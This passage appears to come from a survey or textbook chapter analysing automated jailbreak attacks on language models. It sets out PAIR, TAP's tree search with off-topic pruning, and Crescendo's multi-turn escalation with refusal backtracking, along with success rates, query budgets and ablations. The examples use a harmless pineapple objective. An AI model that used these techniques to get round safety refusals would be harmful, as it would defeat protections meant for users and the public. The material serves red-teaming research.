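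*CoER* (2026) provides a cleaner test of feedback, using prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. An attacker model trained for this task had three attempts at each objective in every condition. It succeeded 38.75% of the time with full feedback and 29.57% with none. Feedback therefore raised the success rate by about nine percentage points with the same number of attempts, though this attacker had learned to use feedback in training and PAIR's has not.

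In *IterInject* (2026), also on prompt injection, a good starting template without iteration succeeded 24.2% of the time, and iteration on a raw request succeeded 18.3% of the time. Combining them raised the success rate to 66.7%. Iteration again adds extra attempts, but the size of the increase suggests that refinement helps most when the first prompt is already nearly right. PAIR's example prompts may help for the same reason.

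The kind of feedback matters as well. A refusal reads much the same whether the prompt nearly worked or had no chance. Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced it with a finer signal, the probability that the target would begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, which GCG also optimises. Their method ranks several prompts by this signal, and a language model explains why the better ones did better. It found 37% of its jailbreaks on Llama 2 after the third iteration, and achieved 60% of objectives, compared with 34% for PAIR. The success rate fell when they gave the language model the prompts in reverse order, so the content of the feedback contributed to the method's success. Unlike PAIR, the method needs access to the probabilities of the target or of a stand-in model.

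A better judge does little to improve the prompts that PAIR's attacker model writes. When Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker model fixed and swapped the judge, better judges were better at picking out the strongest prompt, but the share of objectives for which any of the 25 prompts worked hardly changed. More detailed feedback may help more than a more accurate score. The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) scores each reply on several dimensions, and it beats earlier automated attacks most clearly when queries are scarce. However, it also switches strategies and restarts from its best earlier prompt, so its advantage can't be attributed to the feedback alone.

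Zhang and colleagues found that, in multi-turn attacks, replacing the component that writes prompts changed success rates far more than replacing the component that repairs failed ones. Repeated sampling from one fixed strategy also eventually did about as well as working through a list of different strategies. These results only partly support sampling over repair, because the two strongest prompt writers in the study read the target's replies during the attack.

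Sampling also has a weakness in PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that the streams all begin with the same history and so tend to produce similar prompts. Thirty variations on one idea are much less useful than thirty independent tries. A rewritten prompt starts from a different history, which may help even when the attacker model learns nothing from the reply. In *CoER*, the attacker lost 9.18 points when it got no feedback, but only 2.78 when it got feedback from unrelated tasks. Perhaps it did better with a history simply because it was trained with one, but replies may also help by pushing the attacker model to write something new.

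## Branching and pruning: how TAP searches a tree of prompts

TAP is PAIR with two additions. At each step, the attacker model writes several new versions of a prompt instead of one (branching), and the program discards the versions that look least useful (pruning). Mehrotra and colleagues say TAP takes only a few more lines of code than PAIR.

### Two faults in PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues use branching to address the near-identical opening prompts of PAIR's streams, and pruning to address PAIR's off-topic prompts, which are no longer requests for the objective.

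It might seem wise to send the off-topic prompts anyway. The attacker model would see that they earn nothing and return to the subject. Mehrotra and colleagues considered this and found the reverse:

Pr[ P_i off-topic | P_i−1 off-topic ] > Pr[ P_i off-topic | P_i−1 on-topic ]

Here P_i is the i-th prompt in a conversation with the attacker model. The first probability was higher by up to 50%. The history is a plausible cause, because language models tend to continue in the manner of the text before them. But the difference alone doesn't show this, since a difficult objective could produce a run of off-topic prompts whatever the history contained.

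### One layer of the tree

TAP has three settings: the branching factor b, the width w and the depth d. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the evaluator, which both checks the topic of prompts and judges replies. The tree starts as a single root that holds the objective and an empty history. A leaf is any prompt that has no rewrites below it yet. Each layer goes as follows:

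1. For every leaf, the attacker model reads that leaf's history and writes b new prompts, which become the new leaves.
2. The evaluator compares each new prompt with the objective, and the program deletes the off-topic ones before the target sees them.
3. The target answers each remaining prompt, and the evaluator scores the reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak, so the program returns the prompt and stops. Otherwise it adds the prompt, reply and score to that leaf's history.
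4. If more than w leaves remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores, breaks ties arbitrarily, and deletes the rest.

Suppose a greengrocer role-play in one leaf has just failed against the chatbot that must not explain how to choose a ripe pineapple. The attacker model rewrites the prompt in four ways. One has the greengrocer teach an assistant to pick out a ripe pineapple, one asks for a general lesson on tropical fruit, one asks how to tell when the spiky fruit on the end shelf is ready, and one asks for a story about a pineapple farmer's childhood. The evaluator rejects the general lesson and the story. The target refuses the greengrocer prompt, which scores 1, and answers the spiky-fruit prompt with a vague remark about smell, which scores 4. If the layer has too many leaves, the greengrocer prompt is among the first removed. The attacker model then uses the remark about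 smell to write four new versions of the spiky-fruit prompt, without seeing the target's refusal of the greengrocer prompt.

Each leaf in TAP's tree carries only the history of its own branch, back to the root. Mehrotra and colleagues chose this so that separate branches could pursue different strategies. PAIR's streams also have separate histories, but they never split, and PAIR doesn't drop a weak stream to make room for two versions of a strong one.

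A prompt passes the off-topic test if it requests the same information as the objective, whatever story surrounds the request. In the paper's example, the objective is to learn how to cut down a stop sign. A prompt asking how a criminal would cut one down passes, while a prompt asking how to fix a fallen one fails. The test suits a target that doesn't remember earlier prompts, because a single prompt that doesn't ask for the information will rarely obtain it. It would not suit an attack like Crescendo, because it would prune the harmless questions that Crescendo deliberately opens with.

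### How many prompts reach the target

Suppose the evaluator never finds a prompt off-topic and nothing succeeds. The first layer sends 4 prompts and the second sends 16, of which the program keeps 10. Every later layer has 10 × 4 = 40. Ten layers therefore send

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340

queries. The paper gives a looser ceiling of w × b × d = 400, which treats the first two layers as if they were full.

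The observed averages were mostly under 30 queries, because many attacks succeeded early and off-topic pruning reduced the number of queries in the rest. The Llama 2 results show the effect of pruning almost in isolation, since TAP failed on 96% of the objectives and so could seldom stop early. It still sent only 66.4 queries on average, about a fifth of the maximum of 340. Pruning a prompt avoids both its own query and those of its potential descendants.

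These figures count only queries to the target, so they leave out the two calls made for each deleted prompt, one to the attacker model and one to the evaluator.

### How TAP differs from tree-of-thought reasoning

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a similar search in *Tree of Thoughts* to have language models solve puzzles. In one puzzle, the model must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. It proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each position as sure, maybe or impossible, and the program keeps the best five and extends them. GPT-4 solved 74% of these puzzles this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single line of reasoning.

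Like tree-of-thought prompting, TAP expands a layer, has a language model rate the results and keeps a fixed number of them. But each prompt in TAP's tree is a complete attempt that could succeed as it stands, rather than a partial solution, such as "13 − 9 = 4", that later steps extend. Mehrotra and colleagues say tree-of-thought prompting doesn't apply directly because writing a jailbreak doesn't break down into steps. A TAP branch passes down a record of what failed, but the attacker model's next prompt doesn't have to build on it.

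In the number puzzle, the model rates a position by thinking ahead, whereas TAP scores a prompt using the target's reply, which is better information but requires a query each time. Only TAP's off-topic test resembles the puzzle-solver's rating, because it rules out hopeless prompts before TAP sends them to the target.

Yao and colleagues also compare two ways of generating candidates. Independent sampling works well when there is a lot of room for variety. When there is little, they have the model propose all the candidates at once so that it can avoid repeating itself. TAP samples its four variants independently from the same history, so siblings can still be near-copies. Branching therefore reduces the redundancy in PAIR without removing it, since the attacker model starts from the same history four times instead of twenty or thirty.

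### Results against PAIR on the models of 2023 and 2024

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both attacks on 50 AdvBench objectives, with the same attacker model and evaluator.

| Target | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
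| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

These averages include failed objectives, unlike those Chao and colleagues report for PAIR, so the two sets of query counts are not directly comparable.

TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on all nine targets and used fewer queries on six. But TAP also had a higher query limit. PAIR failed on every Llama 2 objective and averaged exactly 60 queries, so 60 must have been its cap, while TAP could use up to 340. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged nearly twice PAIR's cap, and much of its 36-point lead there may come from the extra queries.

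TAP's higher query cap can't explain its whole lead on GPT-4 Turbo. If its extra 40 points had all come from objectives that needed more than 60 queries, those objectives alone would have raised its average above 24 queries, but the average was 22.5.

That argument relies on the GPT-4 evaluator to judge which attacks succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies by hand without knowing which attack had produced them. By these labels, TAP still beat PAIR on every target, but the margins changed considerably. TAP's lead shrank from 30 points to 14 on GPT-4 (74% against 60%) and from 40 to 18 on GPT-4 Turbo (76% against 58%), a gap small enough for the higher cap to explain. On GPT-4o, the lead grew from 16 points to 26. The paper reports a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 0% for the GPT-4 evaluator. The 0% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which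 put PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo at 58%, compared with the evaluator's 44%.

The best evidence that the tree itself helps is probably Panfilov and colleagues' comparison of TAP and PAIR at equal budget. They cut TAP to about 25 prompts per objective, in four layers of 7, 6, 6 and 6, and kept only the best two leaves after each layer. They also gave PAIR 25 prompts, in five streams of five, and scored every reply afterwards with a separate judge, so that neither attack gained or lost by stopping early. Across their attacker and target pairs, TAP had the highest success rate overall, and it held up best when the target was much more capable than the attacker model.

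Mehrotra and colleagues also tested for overfitting. After finishing their other experiments, they had an uncensored model write 123 new objectives and ran both attacks on them. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 89% of them and PAIR on 60%, almost the same rates as before. Since the new objectives are variations on the old ones, the test shows that TAP wasn't tuned to particular wordings, but not how well it does on other kinds of request.

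### What branching and pruning each contribute

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with either branching or pruning turned off to measure the effect of each. PAIR has neither, so its result serves as the case with both turned off, although PAIR also differs from TAP in depth.

| | Without off-topic pruning | With off-topic pruning |
|---|---|---|
| **One rewrite per prompt** | 44%, 47.1 queries (PAIR) | 48%, 33.1 queries |
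| **Four rewrites per prompt** | 72%, 55.4 queries | 84%, 22.5 queries |

Branching accounts for most of the gain in success, and pruning accounts for most of the reduction in queries. Using both works better than using either alone. The difference between 44% and 48% means little, because it is only two of the 50 objectives.

When TAP doesn't prune off-topic prompts, it sends the target more than twice as many prompts but succeeds less often, because it still keeps at most ten leaves. A refusal scores 1, and an answer to an off-topic prompt should score about the same, so the scores often don't distinguish on-topic prompts that the target refused from off-topic prompts that it answered. If 30 of a layer's 40 prompts are off-topic and all 40 score 1, the program keeps ten more or less at random, and on average only two or three of them will be on-topic. Mehrotra and colleagues note that the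 program may even delete every on-topic prompt in a layer.

The damage then carries over into the next layer, because off-topic prompts tend to produce more off-topic prompts. Suppose the attacker model goes off-topic half the time when it rewrites an on-topic prompt, and 80% of the time when it rewrites an off-topic one. With the topic check, every parent is on-topic, so half of all new prompts are too. If TAP skips the check and keeps leaves at random, the on-topic share settles at about 29%.

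The 36 points that TAP loses without branching may partly reflect chains that ended early, and not only a lack of variety. Because a single chain sends few queries, Mehrotra and colleagues ran 40 chains per objective and counted a success if any of them worked. The average was still only 33.1 queries per objective. The 52% of objectives that failed can therefore have used at most 64 queries each on average, fewer than two per chain, though each chain had room for ten. Most chains must have ended almost at once, probably because a chain has nothing left when the program deletes its only leaf.

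Ranking the leaves by score seems to matter much less than checking their topic. In another test on GPT-4 Turbo, the evaluator could give only two scores, success or failure. Every leaf that survived a layer had therefore failed, so the program could not rank them and kept an arbitrary ten. TAP succeeded on 86% of objectives, one more objective than with the ten-point scale, and used about as many queries. One reason may be that the first two layers hold at most 20 prompts, so many searches ended before the program had to choose between leaves more than once.

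The attacker model's instructions also mattered less in TAP than in PAIR. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed both the example prompts and the written self-assessment, TAP still achieved 82% of objectives, with an average of 35.0 queries. Removing only the examples lowered PAIR's success rate far more, though that test used a different target model. A wide search can apparently make up for weaker individual prompts, but it takes more queries.

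TAP is very sensitive to false positives from its evaluator. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, and TAP sent only 4.4 queries per objective, because the evaluator kept mistaking failures for jailbreaks and ending the search. A simple check for refusal phrases did no better. With Llama Guard as the evaluator and no off-topic pruning, TAP reached 26% and needed 78.7 queries. The choice of evaluator mattered little in Panfilov and colleagues' tests because they let each attack use all its prompts before checking for jailbreaks.

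### Later measurements

TAP has not beaten PAIR in every later comparison. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), each attack succeeded on 60% of HarmBench objectives against Llama 3.1 70B. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a set of requests about crimes under US law, PAIR was clearly the stronger attack on two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. TAP's harmfulness scores on Gemma barely rose above the baseline. A weak or overeager evaluator, or a small tree, could produce such a result.

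TAP's success rates on the same target also vary widely between papers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports 36% on GPT-4o, where Mehrotra and colleagues reported 94%, and 34% on Llama 2, where they reported 4%. A stricter judge can't be the only difference, because the rate on Llama 2 is much higher. TAP's rate on the newer Claude Sonnet 4 was 17%.

The largest test on current models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, in which Franco ran TAP on 7,826 objectives per model, under the same strict judging as PAIR. TAP achieved 8.52% of them on Opus 4.8, 5.02% on Fable 5 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage came from prompts to which it returned no text. Among prompts that got a reply, the rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may partly explain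 its higher rate.

This was a small tree, with b = 3, w = 4 and d = 3, which allows at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries. In the same study, PAIR was allowed four times as many queries and still did slightly worse on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though PAIR was tested on only some of the subject areas. The judges confirmed 54.4% of the successes that TAP's own scorer had flagged on Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than one in six for PAIR. Off-topic pruning may be part of the reason, since it removes prompts whose harmless answers a scorer could mistake for successes.

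About half of TAP's successes on the two Fable models came in the first layer, before any refinement (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). The rest came in the second and third layers, where TAP could send seven times as many prompts but only the harder objectives were left. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite with no search succeeded on 7.63% of objectives, about one percentage point below the full tree search.

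## Escalation: how Crescendo builds on the model's own words

Each PAIR or TAP prompt has to obtain the whole objective at once, because the target receives it in a new chat. Crescendo works over several turns of one conversation, opening with a harmless question on a related topic. It then escalates towards the objective in small steps, each building on something in the target's last reply.

### Escalation and refinement

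Escalation shifts the topic of the conversation so that a request the target would have refused at the start is only a small step from its last answer. Refinement, by contrast, fixes a single request by rewording it.

PAIR and Crescendo differ most in how they treat an answer that is harmless but useful to the attacker. Suppose a chatbot that must not write about pineapples explains why ripe fruit smells sweet. PAIR's judge scores this answer as a failure, and PAIR doesn't show it to the target again. In Crescendo, the answer stays in the target's conversation history, and the attacker can next ask which fruits the explanation applies to.

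Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between repairing a failed prompt and writing the next one. Crescendo needs both, since it refines its prompt after a refusal and escalates after an answer.

Russinovich and colleagues compare escalation to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern well, but it doesn't show that a language model complies for the reasons people do. Their measurements of word probabilities in Llama 2 are more direct evidence about the cause.

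### Crescendo by hand

The attacker opens with a question whose answer can be built on to reach the objective. In later prompts, the attacker rarely or never mentions the objective, but refers to parts of the model's replies and asks the model to expand, combine or reformat them.

After the model produces the forbidden text, the tester can keep asking for a change of tone until the result is as strong as they want. Russinovich and colleagues also had the model rewrite a finished text for the residents of one city, and ran a second escalation in the same chat to add material from copyrighted novels. They then asked ChatGPT and Gemini for a picture to go with the text, and got images that the systems would have refused to make if asked directly.

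Crescendo's inventors tried ten tasks by hand on seven systems, including ChatGPT, two versions of Gemini, Claude 2 and Claude 3. The attack worked in 69 of the 70 combinations, failing only on a drug recipe with Gemini Ultra. This is strong evidence that none of these models was safe from the method. It is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would succeed, because the inventors ran the attack themselves, on tasks they had written, and counted a combination as a success if any of four attempts worked.

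### Crescendomation, step by step

Crescendomation is the tool that automates the attack. Its attacker model gets standing instructions that explain the method, with examples of conversations that worked. The program keeps one history for the target and a separate log for the attacker model, both empty at the start. Each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker model reads the objective, its log and the target's last reply. It writes the next question and a short summary of that reply.
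2. The program adds the question to the target's history, sends the whole history to the target and collects the reply. It also enters the question in the attacker model's log.
3. A model called the Refusal Judge checks whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, the program backtracks. It deletes the question from the target's history, marks it as refused in the attacker model's log, and goes back to step 1.
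4. If the target answered, the program adds the reply to the target's history. A judge scores the reply, and the program adds the score and the summary to the attacker model's log.

The attacker model reads the target's newest reply in full but relies on its own summaries of the older ones, which keeps the log short. The target sees everything it has written except its refusals.

The judge returns a verdict of success or failure, a percentage for how much of the task the reply accomplishes, and an explanation. A Secondary Judge then reads the explanation. Russinovich and colleagues added it because GPT-4, which they use for all the judges, sometimes explained that a reply accomplished the task but still did not label it a success because the content broke safety rules.

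A percentage score may be a poor guide even for an attack that advances gradually. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar attack, R³, whose judge scores every reply from 0 to 100. On HarmBench objectives, conversations that had scored above 20 were two to five times as likely to succeed later as those that hadn't, but higher scores added little to the likelihood of success. The score showed whether the target had begun to engage with the task, but was a weak measure of how close the attack was to succeeding.

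### Ten rounds, ten backtracks, ten runs

Russinovich and colleagues ran the attack ten times for each objective, with a limit of ten rounds and ten backtracks per run. Every run starts with empty histories, but the runs differ because all the models sample their words at a temperature of 0.5.

The maximum number of prompts depends on whether a backtrack uses up a round. In the published pseudocode it does, so a run sends the target at most 10 prompts, and ten runs send at most 100. In the version Microsoft released, *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo*, a refused question doesn't count as a turn, so a run with PyRIT's default limits of ten turns and ten backtracks can send 20 prompts, and ten runs can send 200.

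The experiments probably used the second rule. In one, Russinovich and colleagues kept ten rounds but raised the number of backtracks allowed to twenty. Under the rule in the pseudocode, this could not have changed anything, because ten refusals use up all ten rounds.

Other researchers set their own limits. *PsychoPass* (2026), which used the PyRIT version, allowed eight turns and only two backtracks. The success rates that different papers report for Crescendo may therefore be based on very different numbers of turns and backtracks.

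### One run on a harmless objective

The forbidden text is again a paragraph on how to choose a ripe pineapple. The attacker model opens by asking why fruit smells stronger as it ripens. The target explains, and adds that smell is a useful guide when a fruit has a thick skin. The judge scores this reply 0%. The attacker then asks which thick-skinned fruits shoppers find hardest to assess, and the target describes melons and then a spiky fruit with a crown of leaves. The judge scores this reply 20%.

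The attacker model now escalates too quickly by asking outright for a paragraph on choosing a ripe pineapple, and the target refuses. The program deletes the question from the target's history, which again ends with the exchange about the spiky fruit. The attacker model's log still contains the question, marked as refused.

The attacker model takes a smaller step and sends a question about what signs to look for in the last fruit on the list. The target's reply lists a sweet smell at the base, a golden colour and a good weight, and the judge scores the reply at 70%. The last prompt is a request to turn those signs into a paragraph for a shopping guide. The target writes the paragraph, and the judge scores it at 100%.

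The target received five prompts, but its final conversation history contains only four. None of the four names the pineapple, and the history contains no refusal.

The attacker also refined its prompt once in this run, asking for less after the refusal. PAIR can't do this without drifting off its objective, because each of its prompts has to obtain everything. In a continuing conversation, an attacker can ask for part now and the rest later.

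### Why the attacker remembers what the target forgets

Crescendo deletes a refusal from the target's history because a target that still sees its own refusal may keep refusing. It keeps the refusal and the refused question in the attacker model's log because the attacker model might well ask the same thing again without them.

Novikova and colleagues measured the two effects separately in R³. They gave the attack five runs per objective, targeting Llama 3 8B on the Crescendo paper's task list and GPT-4o on HarmBench.

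| What happens to a failed turn | Success within five runs |
|---|---|
| The target forgets it; the attacker keeps a compact note of what failed and why | 51.1% |
| The target forgets it; the attacker gets the judge's explanation | 48.3% |
| Both forget it | 36.1% |
| The target still sees it; the attacker keeps a compact note | 35.6% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because the attacker reads the raw conversation in both, and only the explanation of the failure differs. Remembering failed turns added about 12 percentage points. Deleting those turns from the conversation had almost no effect when the attacker also forgot them.

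These numbers don't apply directly to Crescendo. R³ deletes any turn that fails to raise the judge's score, including turns that the target answered, so it deletes far more turns than Crescendo does. It rejected about half of all its turns, and only 15–21% of rejections were immediately followed by an accepted turn. R³ also tells its attacker why a turn failed. In Microsoft's version of Crescendo, the attacker model is given the refused question and told that it was refused, but has to infer the reason.

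Russinovich and colleagues tested backtracking in Crescendo by allowing 0, 5 or 10 backtracks against GPT-4 on their own list of 15 tasks. The effect varied by task. A blog post about a politician's supposed mental decline worked in every run without backtracking, whereas an extremist manifesto was hard to obtain without it. Doubling the rounds to twenty only partly made up for the lost backtracks. We would expect this if a refusal left in the history keeps hindering the attack, since extra rounds let the attacker ask more questions but don't remove the refusal.

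### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

In their main comparison, Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendomation against PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking, the Contextual Interaction Attack and Chain of Attack on 50 AdvBench objectives and two target models. In the table, "average" is the share of all runs that succeeded, and "any run" is the share of objectives for which at least one run succeeded.

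| Attack | GPT-4: average | GPT-4: any run | Gemini Pro: average | Gemini Pro: any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Chain of Attack has the same figure in both columns because the researchers ran it once, with its built-in parallel runs. They ran each of the other attacks ten times.

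In their abstract, Russinovich and colleagues put Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 at "29-61%". Crescendo scored 56.2%, which is 16 points above PAIR and 34 above Chain of Attack, and the abstract's figures are those gaps divided by Crescendo's own score. This is an unusual way to state an improvement, and readers could easily mistake the figures for percentage points. Dividing by the rival's score, as people normally do, gives larger improvements of 41% and 155%. The "49-71%" for Gemini Pro is also relative to Crescendo's score, and the gap there is 40 to 59 points.

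On GPT-4, Crescendo outperformed PAIR mostly by achieving more of the 50 objectives at least once. PAIR failed in all ten runs on 12 objectives, while Crescendo did so on only one, a guide to manipulating someone into suicide, which none of the automated attacks obtained. Counting only the objectives that each attack achieved at least once, PAIR succeeded in 53% of runs and Crescendo in 57%. On Gemini Pro, Crescendo also achieved more objectives than PAIR, but it was more reliable on them too, succeeding in 83% of runs by the same calculation, compared with 41% for PAIR.

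The 16-point lead on GPT-4 also depends on how well PAIR performed in this test. In the AdvBench tests by Chao and colleagues and by Mehrotra and colleagues, PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 was higher than Crescendo's average here. Those tests used different judges and probably different versions of GPT-4. The attacker model also differed, because Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker for every method to make the comparison fair. That choice may have favoured Crescendo, since a safety-trained attacker model is less likely to refuse to write an innocent-looking question than one of PAIR's disguised requests.

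Many-shot jailbreaking may also have been at a disadvantage. The original code was not available, so the researchers rebuilt the attack with examples from another dataset, and they used 100 examples instead of the usual 128 to stay within GPT-4's usage limits.

The any-run figures also need some caution. A run counts as a success if the judge accepts any one of its replies, so over ten runs of up to ten answered turns, the judge has up to 100 chances to make a mistake in the attack's favour. The researchers read the highest-scoring replies themselves to catch such errors. Averages over runs are less affected by this problem and are a better guide to what a single conversation is likely to achieve.

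On 100 randomly chosen HarmBench tasks, again with GPT-4 as the target, Crescendo had an average success rate of 63.2% and succeeded on 91% of tasks in at least one run. Many-shot jailbreaking averaged 38.9% and succeeded at least once on 70% of tasks. The similar result on a second test set makes it less likely that Crescendo works only on AdvBench's wording.

### Other targets and the number of turns

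To keep costs down, Russinovich and colleagues tested more models on shorter lists of tasks. On the 12 AdvBench tasks that GPT-4 picked as the most severe, the attack succeeded in at least a fifth of the runs for every task on all five models. On the researchers' own 15 tasks, Claude 3 Opus and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused more questions than the other models, and the attack succeeded somewhat less often against them. Size didn't seem to matter for Llama 2, since the 7-billion-parameter version resisted about as well as the 70-billion one. The attack never succeeded against either version on the same two tasks, the manifesto and a sexually explicit scene.

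Successful conversations could be very short. The researchers ran the attack ten times for each combination of 15 tasks and five models, and they report the fewest turns in any successful run, so a typical success took longer. The attack never succeeded for three of the 75 combinations, but it succeeded within four turns for 66 of the other 72. The minimum averaged 2.1 turns for GPT-3.5, 2.8 for GPT-4 and 3.3 for Claude 3 Opus, where the hardest task took ten turns.

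In 13 of the 72 combinations, the quickest run succeeded in a single turn. These runs had no earlier answer to build on, so escalation cannot explain their success. Nine of the 13 were opinion pieces about climate change, an election or vaccines, which the models may have written in response to any polite request. Crescendo's success rate on such tasks therefore includes some objectives that the models were never well protected against. The slower successes, such as the two on GPT-4 that took at least six turns, are better evidence for escalation.

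More rounds also helped with some tasks. Raising the limit on GPT-4 from ten rounds to twenty markedly increased success in eliciting an article on the supposed soothing effects of self-harm and one calling homosexuality a choice. A longer conversation gives the attacker both more room to escalate and more attempts, and this test doesn't separate the two effects.

### Where the tool failed and a person succeeded

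Crescendomation failed in all ten runs on nine of the 100 HarmBench tasks. Russinovich and colleagues then tried those nine by hand and succeeded on all of them. Manual attacks had also obtained the manifesto and the explicit scene from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Crescendomation never did.

The failures on these tasks therefore came from the tool's limits rather than the target model's defences. One plausible cause is the attacker model, GPT-4, whose own safety training may have held it back most on the worst objectives, where a person could carry on. A person can also notice a useful phrase in a reply when the tool's summary leaves it out. The researchers don't say how many tries the nine tasks took, so the result doesn't show how much better people are than the tool.

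An automated success rate can understate the risk. If a model withstands Crescendomation, its developer has learnt only that one attacker model, with one set of instructions, failed in ten runs.

### Later measurements

Zhang and colleagues ran their own version of Crescendo on 159 HarmBench behaviours and 21 models. Instead of checking separately for refusals, their version rewrites a question whenever the judge gives the lowest of five scores. The success rate was 78.6% on GPT-4o, 62.9% on Gemini 3 Pro, 30.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2% on GPT-5. The most vulnerable open-weight model was the small Ministral 3 8B, at 87.4%.

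Other tests of the same models give very different numbers. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), Crescendo failed almost completely on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, although it succeeded 43 times on one set of objectives against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Novikova and colleagues measured a success rate of only 4.4% on GPT-4o in a single run on HarmBench, using an early-2024 Mistral model as the attacker. Differences in test setup explain the gap between 4.4% and 78.6% on GPT-4o, so a low rate from a weak attacker is weak evidence of how well the target resists Crescendo.

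Repeated runs still raise the success rate on newer models. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that Crescendo succeeded on 10.7% of HarmBench objectives against Claude Opus 4.6 in one attempt and on 40.9% within ten. If every objective had the same 10.7% chance each time, ten independent attempts would have reached 68%. Crescendo must therefore succeed more often on some objectives and fail on others however many times it runs.

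Training a model against single prompts did not reliably protect it either. The 2025 paper *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* tested automated Crescendo attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a safeguard meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The paper counted 54.2% of the attacks as successes.

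The closest figures for the newest models come from tests that mix single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. It doesn't report results for Crescendo separately.

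## Why a gradual conversation can succeed where a direct request fails

Crescendo often obtains text that the same model refuses to write when someone asks for it outright. Russinovich and colleagues explain this by what the target has already written. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text in front of it, especially recent text.
2. The target's own replies are part of that text and have a particularly strong influence.
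3. Each prompt asks for only a little more than the last reply contained, so no single step triggers a refusal.
4. After enough steps, the conversation holds so much related text that the target writes what it would have refused to write at the start.

The claim that models tend to continue a pattern is the best supported of these. Russinovich and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a friendly sentence followed by the word "You" and measured the probability that a particular swear word would come next. The probability rose as they added angrier and cruder sentences to the context. But any model that predicts text should behave like this, with or without safety training, so the test doesn't show that context can overcome a refusal.

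In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency when they trained an attacker model to hold whole conversations. The attacker learned to send the same message every turn, and the target began repeating its own reply, so they had to add a penalty for repetition.

Refusals tend to repeat as well. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) put long series of related questions to three open-weight models. On one set of questions designed to test refusal, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% after an answer. But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so two refusals in a row may mean only that both questions were equally harmful. The effect shrank when they shuffled the questions. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic, but we would also expect the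 effect to shrink if it came from the similarity of neighbouring questions.

### The profanity experiment

Russinovich and colleagues also tested the whole argument by leaving turns out of their three-turn conversation with Llama 2 70B about a swear word. In prompt A, they ask for a short history of English profanity. In prompt B, they ask for a short history of the word, which they refer to by a common euphemism. In prompt C, they ask for a paragraph using "it". Prompt C′ is the same request with the euphemism in place of "it".

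| Last prompt | Prompts sent before it | Success of the last prompt |
|---|---|---|
| B | none | 36.2% |
| B | A | 99.99% |
| C | B only | 17.3% |
| C | A, then B | 99.9% |
| C′ | A, then B | below 1% |

Without A, the chance of getting through both B and C is 0.362 × 0.173, or about 6%. Asking A first, a harmless question about a broader topic, raises it to over 99%.

The last row doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, because the target almost certainly refuses even though its history contains the same related text as in the row above. The euphemism alone can't explain the refusal, because B also contains it and succeeds. The target seems to refuse when a prompt openly asks it to use the word. In this conversation, neither context nor indirect wording was enough alone, because C usually failed without A, and C′ failed even with A.

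The researchers also examined which part of the target's reply to B made C succeed. They cut the reply down to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of success rose to nearly 100%, and the fourth sentence raised it the most. When they left that sentence out, the probability still reached 100%, so the attack didn't depend on any one sentence. Sentences that called the word controversial interrupted the rise.

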